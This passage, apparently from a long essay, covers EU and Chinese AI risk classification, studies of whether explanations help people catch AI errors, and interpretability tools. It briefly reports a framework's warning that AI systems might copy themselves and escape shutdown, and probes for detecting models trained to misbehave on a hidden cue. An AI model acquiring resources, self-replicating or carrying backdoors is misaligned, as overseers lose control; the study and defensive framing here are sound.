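The EU AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it mostly sorts systems by what people use them for and doesn't require anyone to calculate the risk of each one. *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the usual names for the Act's four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

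| Level | Examples | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring people on their social behaviour | A ban | February 2025 |
| High, as a listed use | Hiring, credit scoring, border control | Testing, documentation, transparency, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High, through product law | AI in medical devices or lifts | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that AI is involved | August 2026 |
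| Minimal | Spam filters, most video games | No specific duties | – |

Lawmakers first planned for the high-risk duties to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. Until December 2027, a European employer can use an opaque hiring tool without meeting these duties, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

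A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only looks for duplicate applications. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, makes the first judgment about whether the exemption applies and must document it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples, which should make these judgments more uniform.

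### What the Act expects people to understand

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it becomes dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. If a program gives a scan a score of 0.8, for example, the hospital must be able to find out whether 80% of such scans show cancer or the scan only looks more suspicious than most. The hospital does not have to be able to find out how the network arrived at the score.

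Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the system be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. She must also be able to remain aware of her tendency to defer to it. All the knowledge this requires is about how the system behaves. A radiologist who knows that a program misses small tumours in dense tissue understands a limitation, even if nobody knows which weights cause it.

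Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects her, and she thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant might learn that a program ranked her 212th out of 300, that the employer interviewed the first 20, and that her short work history counted against her most. The finding about her work history may come from a post-hoc explanation, and the Act sets no standard for how faithful that explanation must be.

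The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, as other EU law sometimes does for credit. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

As the stakes rise, the Act requires more knowledge of how a system behaves and makes that knowledge available to more people. None of the three articles requires anyone to understand the network's internal computation, even for the most dangerous uses the Act permits.

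### China's Framework 2.0

In September 2025, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls the framework a technical document and its work on risk grading exploratory.

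The framework grades risk by the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of application. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists the resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The same use can therefore change level. For example, a homework helper could move up if its maker installs a more capable model, or if it spreads from one school to the whole country.

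Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather high-level, and its drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt it. In its framework for classifying AI risks, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry (數位發展部) also leaves the detailed rules to sector regulators.

In July 2026, TC260 opened a consultation on a national grading standard, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard*. Under the draft, as described in China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, a grader would first identify risks from the scenario, the system's intelligence and the task, which might be generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously. The grader would then assess the probability and severity of harm, and the strictest applicable criterion would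 determine the overall level. Such standards are usually voluntary, but regulators often use them to judge compliance with binding laws.

Chinese guidance treats poor explainability as a risk in itself. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that the "black-box or grey-box" reasoning of deep learning makes errors hard to correct and responsibility hard to trace. It called on developers to clearly and accurately explain a system's internal structure and the reasoning that produces its results. This requirement goes well beyond Articles 13 and 14, and nobody can yet meet it for a large neural network. Geopolitechs reports that Version 2.0 still includes explainability among its technical measures, alongside kill switches.

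TC260's draft *网络安全标准实践指南* (January 2026), roughly "practice guide to cybersecurity standards", asks organisations to test explainability and transparency when AI is involved in major decisions. It also asks them to test whether a decision holds when the input is disturbed, and to look for backdoors. For AI that controls a physical device, it asks them to test whether the system avoids unplanned collisions and moves without violent shaking or frequent stalling.

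The guide also requires the organisations that build and run an application to each have a safety maturity level at least as high as the application's risk level, so a careless operator should not run a dangerous application, however good the model is. It acknowledges that some accidents will remain unexplained. Where AI could injure people, it encourages operators to arrange in advance for immediate relief to victims of serious accidents, regardless of fault, so that victims do not have to wait for an explanation that may never come. However, relief alone does not hold anyone accountable for the decision to use the system.

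Version 2.0 puts much more emphasis on loss of control than version 1.0 did. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports a new principle on preventing it and a warning that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. An appendix calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and Sheehan and Singer note that the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. An operator still has to notice the danger in time, and a system that copies itself might prevent the switch from reaching every copy.

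### What the grades track

Seven variables seem to matter most for how much people need to know about an opaque system. The EU considers several of them only when the Commission adds a new use to the high-risk list.

| Variable | EU AI Act | China's framework and draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Yes | Yes |
| Reversibility | When adding a use to the list | Not a named factor |
| Time to intervene | No | Not a named factor |
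| People affected at once | When adding a use to the list | Yes, as scale of application |
| Range of inputs | No | Partly, through the level of intelligence |
| Degree of autonomy | When adding a use to the list | Yes, through the level of intelligence |
| Presence of an adversary | No, but high-risk systems must resist attacks | Not a named factor, but the draft guide asks for tests against attacks |

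A program that ranks ten applicants for a baker, who then reads all ten letters, is in the same class under the EU AI Act as one that rejects 100,000 applicants by itself. Article 14 partly makes up for this by requiring oversight measures to fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

The lack of any grade for time to intervene is more serious, because the time available affects which kind of transparency is useful. A radiologist with an hour can read a page of reasons, but a driver with ten seconds needs a clear alarm. When there is no time at all, an explanation is useful only to investigators afterwards, so developers need to know in advance where the system fails so that they can limit its use. A scheme that only requires more information as the harm gets worse could give the driver more than they have time to read.

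The view is also harder to apply when a system has adversaries. If a border agency publishes which cues its system relies on, smugglers will learn to avoid them, so the agency has good reason to tell auditors more and the public less. The Act takes this approach in its registration rules. It requires many high-risk systems to be registered in an EU database, but puts those for law enforcement and border control in a section the public cannot see.

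A scheme that tracks every variable still has to combine them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. It scores up to twelve dimensions from 1 to 3 and averages the scores. An agent that scores 3 on one dimension and 1 on the other eleven averages less than 1.2, which looks safe even if that one dimension could lead to a disaster. ARC therefore also uses the highest single score when it sets the final tier. The Chinese draft standard addresses the same problem by applying the strictest criterion.

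### Photographs, scans and a border

Suppose a company trains one image classifier and adapts it for three customers. A phone maker uses it to sort holiday photographs, a hospital to screen scans for tumours, and a border agency to control who may enter. The classifier is about equally opaque in all three uses.

At the border, the EU grade depends on what the agency compares. Identifying travellers is a listed high-risk use, but the Act makes an exception for verifying travel documents, such as checking a traveller's face against her own passport. The table gives the EU classes and my best guess at the Chinese levels, which

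 depend on a draft standard and on the judgment of the grader.

| Use | EU class | Likely Chinese level | Explanation under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs | Minimal | Low | No |
| Screening scans | High, through product law | Considerable in one hospital, perhaps major in a national programme | No |
| Checking a face against a passport | Outside the high-risk list | Moderate or considerable | No |
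| Checking faces against a watch list | High, as a listed use | Major | Yes, unless another law restricts it |

The exception for passports is supported by the fact that comparing travellers with their own passports produces far fewer wrong matches than comparing them with a watch list. Suppose 50,000 travellers arrive each day, the watch list has 10,000 faces, and the classifier wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Checking everyone against the list takes 500 million comparisons and produces about 500 false alarms a day. Checking everyone against their own passport takes only 50,000 comparisons, and a wrong match matters only if the traveller is an impostor.

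If cameras identify people at a distance without their active involvement, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule for border control as disproportionate.

Article 86 gives the hospital patient no right to an explanation, even though a missed tumour could kill her, because it does not cover systems that are high-risk only through product law. A traveller who loses an afternoon to a false match may well have that right. This difference makes more sense if explanations are meant to let people contest what an authority decides about them than if explanations should increase with the harm, as the proportionate view suggests.

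The Chinese scheme takes more account of scale than the EU's. The EU puts the scan classifier in the same class whether it serves one hospital or a whole country, although nationwide use would repeat the same mistake on far more patients.

### When accuracy competes with transparency

Higher stakes also make accuracy more valuable, which is a problem for the proportionate view when an opaque model is more accurate than a readable one. Suppose an opaque program finds 18 more tumours in a screening programme than a readable one, with the same number of false alarms. The readable program is the better choice only if its reasons help radiologists find more than 18 tumours that they would otherwise have missed. The choice matters little for holiday photographs and is hardest in high-stakes uses, where the proportionate view calls for the most transparency.

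Rudin would reply that a better readable model might close the gap. But much of the conflict disappears anyway once we separate information about a system's behaviour from restrictions on its form. A provider can publish how often its program misses tumours in dense tissue without making the program any less accurate. It may lose accuracy if a regulator makes it replace the program with a readable one. The Act asks for behavioural information and, in Article 15, for an appropriate level of accuracy, but it does not require readable models. I think this is the most defensible version of the view

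, because it lets the evidence grow with the stakes without assuming that a simpler model is always safer.

### Models without a fixed use

Risk classes based on use work well for a system that only classifies scans. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which can both suggest recipes and rank job applicants. The EU places separate duties on the makers of such models, but whether a system counts as high-risk still depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states.

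Suppose a small firm uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, although its provider never intended this. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a firm that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The firm would have to document the accuracy and limitations of a system it did not build. The original provider must normally help by supplying information, but not if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The duty to be transparent can therefore fall on a firm that has almost none of the information it must disclose.

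The Chinese factors fit these models somewhat better, because a more capable model can receive a higher grade in the same scenario. TC260's draft guide also requires new tests when the scenario, the level of intelligence or the scale changes significantly. But someone has to notice the change, and a user who switches from asking a chatbot about recipes to asking about chest pain has moved it into a medical scenario without telling anyone.

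### Compliance without control

Even if a provider documents a stop button and a deployer appoints someone to press it, that person might not press it in time. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises writers who discuss human oversight without distinguishing it from control. It also questions the assumption that oversight is effective, which it finds in the AI Act as well.

The watch list shows that an officer can understand a classifier's error rate and often overrule it without providing useful oversight. Suppose five of the day's 50,000 travellers are on the list, and the classifier flags all five, along with 500 travellers who are not on it. An officer who dismisses every alarm without looking will be right 99% of the time. She may have read the instructions and know the false alarm rate exactly. Her record of overruling the classifier will look like evidence of independent judgment,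 even though she let in all five people the system was meant to stop.

A border agency could test an officer's oversight of a face recognition system by mixing the faces of volunteers on a test list into the ordinary alarms and counting how many she catches. If she catches 19 out of 20, that is some evidence that her oversight works. If she catches none, better instructions may not help. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A regulator who wanted control as well as documents could ask for such a minimum, and for a higher one at a border than in a photo album.

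## Whether explanations help people catch errors

A border agency whose officers miss people on the watch list could display the features that led to each alarm, hoping that officers will notice when the reasons are bad. Anyone who thinks control requires understanding relies on a similar hope, as does a regulator who asks for more transparency as the stakes rise. In studies of thousands of people, from online crowdworkers to radiologists, explanations have often made people more willing to accept an answer but have less often helped them notice that it was wrong.

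An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone catch an error, which makes the results easy to misread. Suppose a program diagnoses 80% of cases correctly and a doctor working alone diagnoses 60%. If the explanations persuade her to copy the program every time, her accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, but she catches none of the program's errors. Oversight improves only if people accept fewer of the program's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.

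### A model people could read

Rudin would give people a model simple enough to follow, which avoids unfaithful post-hoc explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how people use such a model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's formula, including how much it added for each bathroom and square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used two features of the apartment for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions made the same predictions for nearly all of these apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

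People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But for ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature version's output followed theirs. Following the predictions more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about three times in a thousand. A second experiment with 750 new participants replicated the result.

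The most likely reason is overload, since people who could see the formula had more to read and may have overlooked the strange layout. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared. People also corrected the visible formula better in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing it.

The participants were laypeople working for a small flat fee, and a judge who used Rudin's three rules every day might do better. Still, someone who understands a formula perfectly can fail to notice that it works badly for the case in front of her.

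### Reasons attached to an answer

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose an AI system about as accurate as their participants, so that people could gain little by copying it. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beer and books were favourable, and to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People working with the system did better than either people or the system alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

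Professional training does not clearly solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians in 13 American states to make diagnoses from nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were images meant to show what the model had relied on.

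Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. If explanations work as regulators hope, they should have helped most with the biased models, but they recovered only 2.3 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

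*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which explanations added little to accuracy. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

### Trials with language models

Language models can explain themselves in fluent prose, which a doctor can read more easily than a heatmap. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such explanations help people who cannot solve the problem themselves. They gave questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, to five groups of 25 high school graduates. Each person judged eight answers,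 half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people without informing them. Their figures are slightly more favorable, since people who saw the reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. People caught the most errors when they saw arguments on both sides. But each percentage for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgments, and the difference between two groups of that size commonly varies by about seven points by chance, which is as large as the improvement.

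*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the value of an explanation depends on the task. In one study, 27 people tried to infer the missing panels of visual patterns. They were right 37% of the time alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Then seeing an explanation barely changed their accuracy (49%) but made them more confident.

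With LSAT questions, the explanations did what their supporters hope. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 people into four groups and gave them answers from ChatGPT, six right and four wrong:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
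| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations scored higher than the 60% the AI scored alone, which they could not have done by copying its answers. This is the best evidence here that explanations can improve oversight, but it comes from groups of 20, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the errors.

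*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger medical trial, in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Some worked without AI. Others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list of five brought no clear benefit.

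Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their results support this only weakly. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave the short answer, a difference that could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step format kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for this difference statistically, but it had no significant effect in the cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format.

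Radiologists also followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30%) as with the short answer (25% to 31%). When they saw a list of possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong top suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. Doctors routinely compare several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, so the radiologists may have taken the list as a sign that this comparison had already been done carefully.

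### People and machines together

If people reliably caught a machine's errors while keeping its correct answers, the two together would beat the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies and found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

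Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 54 experiments allowed a comparison with the AI alone. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If the better of the two averaged 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would average 76.5.

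*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a typical case, a 2024 trial that tested 50 physicians on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model must have rejected, or never asked for, much correct advice, so people can also oversee a model badly by overruling it too much.

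In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. The explanations may only have led them to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were. The finding is exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Comparing people who used AI with people working alone also cannot show whether anyone caught an error.

### Why people accept wrong answers

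Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The wrong suggestions therefore misled people who could usually have rated the images correctly themselves.

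Reasons can strengthen this tendency because people treat them as a sign of competence. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 57% of the written reasoning. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so they could hardly show how the first model reached its answers. When participants found the written reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

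Checking an AI's answer also takes effort, and people may reasonably decide it isn't worth it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much people relied on the AI when it was wrong depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much they could earn. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that explanations can reduce overreliance when they change that balance.

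Suppose a clerk uses an AI system to answer questions about leases. One answer in 20 is wrong, and she loses an hour to each error she misses, or an average of three minutes per answer. Checking every answer saves her time if each check takes one minute, but not if it takes ten. If the system improves until only one answer in 200 is wrong, she loses an average of 18 seconds per answer, and even a one-minute check takes longer than it saves. She may then stop checking just as the remaining errors become rare and surprising. A tenant who could lose her home over one of those errors would want the clerk to keep checking, but it is the clerk who has to spend the time.

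### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. To help with oversight, an explanation must therefore make a wrong answer easier to detect.

Suppose a program claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. A user given only that answer would have to try dividing by 23 primes, from 2 up to 83, to find one that works. If the program adds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, she can confirm the claim with one multiplication. If it claims that 8,053 is 83 × 97, the same multiplication shows her the mistake. She doesn't need to know how the program found the factors, or even whether it used them to reach its answer, so an unfaithful explanation can still be good for checking.

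A heatmap on a chest X-ray usually doesn't help a doctor catch the network's errors. It may show that the network relied on a patch in the lower left lung, but it could highlight the same patch whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. The doctor still has to decide whether the patch is pneumonia, just as she would without the heatmap.

This condition fits most of the experiments. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants could not check, and one-sided arguments made participants more trusting without making them noticeably better at spotting errors. LSAT questions, by contrast, contain the whole argument, so readers can compare each step of an explanation with it. However, Cohen and colleagues conclude only that the best kind of support depends on the task, and ease of checking cannot fully explain the results, because expert explanations of the same LSAT questions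 helped much less than the language model's. Designers can use the condition to decide what an explanation must do, but they still have to test whether a particular explanation does it.

Fok and Weld also point out that for most tasks, no explanation makes the AI's answer easy to check. Predictions of future arrests are one example, though an explanation may still help a judge check the inputs. If it lists five prior offences as a basis for the score and the file shows two, she can quickly spot the error. This helps her find mistakes in the data, but not in how the model uses the data.

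### Rules that assume a capable overseer

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that the policies rely on abilities people do not show in experiments, such as recognising an algorithm's bad recommendations and overruling only those. He also warned that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person overseeing it. That person then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

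Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. Agencies usually appoint an overseer and assume that she is effective. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough.

Some financial regulators have similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. A bank could keep a senior manager answerable for a lending model even if nobody reviewed each loan. This would preserve accountability, which is one requirement of control, but give up the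 idea that a reviewer can correct each output. The manager would need another way to catch errors, such as auditing a sample of loans or limiting the model to small ones.

### Whether oversight can be repaired

These findings may reflect the conditions people work under rather than an inability to oversee AI systems. Supporters of human oversight argue that better interfaces, more training and manageable workloads would help people catch more errors.

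The evidence for better interfaces is promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Some physicians also received a nudge that combined a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy with a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

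The traffic light shows physicians which of ChatGPT's answers deserve a closer look, much like the note about unusual apartments, but it doesn't explain how ChatGPT reached those answers. It works only if the other models tend to detect ChatGPT's mistakes. If all four models learned the same mistake from similar training data, the light would be green even though the answer was wrong.

Other interventions mainly make people more sceptical. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), measures such as making people think before they see the AI's answer have reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. People who reject more answers, whether right or wrong, catch more errors but also dismiss more good advice.

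Training has a mixed record too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. When three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, physicians scored 14 points lower than colleagues who received no such errors. No group worked without AI, so part of this gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not fully protect the physicians from the errors.

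A course could instead teach people where a particular model tends to fail. An earlier attempt brought little benefit, but *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) argues that the approach deserves another try. The course needs to teach patterns in which the model is wrong unusually often, and each pattern must cover many cases because nobody can remember hundreds of small exceptions. Success should be measured by whether people recognise when not to trust the model, since someone may rightly distrust it on a tax question and still get the answer wrong because she doesn't know tax law.

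Limiting workload should help when people lack the time to check. A guard who has ten seconds for a check that takes fifteen will miss things even if she is well trained. But the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, so extra time alone does not guarantee careful checking. The AI system can also discourage people from correcting it. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the systems penalise the person meant to override them, because a model's training determines how it responds to correction, and a user who gets a bad response can only start over.

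### A trial that could decide the question

A convincing trial would give professionals their normal workload and let the system make its own mistakes at its normal rate. One group would see only the system's answers, a second would also see its explanations, and a third would see the answers with equally long and fluent text that didn't help them check the answers. If people with real explanations caught more errors than both other groups, without overruling more correct answers, the explanations would be doing what regulators want. If the unhelpful text worked just as well, the benefit would come from something else, such as slowing people down. The trial should also record how well the system does alone, to check that human oversight doesn't make the results worse.

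*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, a 2026 paper, proposes placing known errors in a model's reasoning and asking people to identify the step where each occurs, or to say that they cannot tell. This distinguishes someone who has found the mistake from someone who rejects the answer on a hunch.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the system is wrong in one case in 50, and people catch half of its errors without explanations and 60% with them. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 390 errors, or nearly 20,000 cases, in each group. This is probably one reason experimenters make the AI wrong 30% to 50% of the time. But people may be more suspicious of a system that errs so often than of one that is rarely wrong. A hospital could reduce the number of cases needed by mixing known errors into ordinary work, as a border agency could with its volunteers,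 provided someone removed the errors before they reached a patient.

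## Whether the reasoning of large models can be read

When a language model explains a diagnosis to a radiologist, the explanation may not match how the model reached the diagnosis. Some researchers try to get closer to the real computation by examining the numbers inside the network while it runs. Others read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Both methods have revealed faults in models, but neither can show that a model has none. The chain of thought has also recently become less informative.

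### Tools for looking inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers called activations. The model's weights stay the same after training, but its activations change with every input, so researchers study the activations to find out what the model is doing at a given moment.

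The simplest tool is a probe. A researcher records the activations for a few thousand true statements and a few thousand false ones, then fits a formula that separates the two groups:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and the fitting procedure sets the other numbers. A high score means that the activations resemble those for false statements. Probes need so little computation that they can be run on every answer. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried them on models they had trained to misbehave when a certain cue appeared. The probes scored a random bad case higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. But misbehaviour that researchers plant may be easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises by itself. A probe is also trained for only the property someone chose, and it may instead detect something that merely accompanies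 that property, as the wolf classifier detected snow.

Looking at single units rarely helps, because most of them respond to many unrelated concepts. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei explains that this lets a model express more concepts than it has units. Suppose a network has two units and three concepts. "Paris" activates the first unit, "guitar" activates the second, and "rain" activates both. If both units are active, the text could be about rain or about a guitar in Paris.

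A sparse autoencoder deals with this by preferring short descriptions. It is a second network, which learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, one for each concept, and rebuilds the activations h from as few of them as possible. Its training minimises

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where fᵢ is how strongly concept i is present. The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second charges a price for every concept used. If each direction has length 1, describing the two units as rain costs about 1.4λ and describing them as a guitar in Paris costs 2λ. The autoencoder will therefore report rain, which is usually right if guitars in Paris are rare but wrong when the text really is about one.

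Researchers call the resulting concepts features. Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in its mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music that expresses discontent. Unlike a probe, this method can find concepts nobody thought to look for. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

Other researchers trace circuits, the chains through which features activate one another. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Such a trace explains one answer, and in 2025 Anthropic had traced only a small number of the millions of circuits Amodei expected to exist, mostly by hand.

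Finally, researchers can steer a model by changing its activations while it runs. Anthropic amplified a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering is also a good way to check what the other tools find. If removing a pattern leaves the model's answer unchanged, the pattern may have been a by-product rather than a cause of the answer.

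| Tool | Detects | Predicts | Changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | One property chosen in advance | Only if the property shows up before the behaviour does | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many concepts, some of them unexpected | Weakly | Only when combined with steering |
| Tracing | The steps behind a single answer | What happens if someone alters a step | Only when combined with steering |
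| Steering | Whether a pattern affects the answer | Little by itself | Yes, sometimes with side effects |

### Words a model does not write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a newer tool from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens. It turns activations into a list of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later in the text.

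To build the lens, they measured how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ would alter the activations at the final layer. They averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The averaging removes whatever use a concept happens to have in a single prompt and leaves the general tendency to mention it. To read the activations h_ℓ, a researcher computes

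softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into proportions. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

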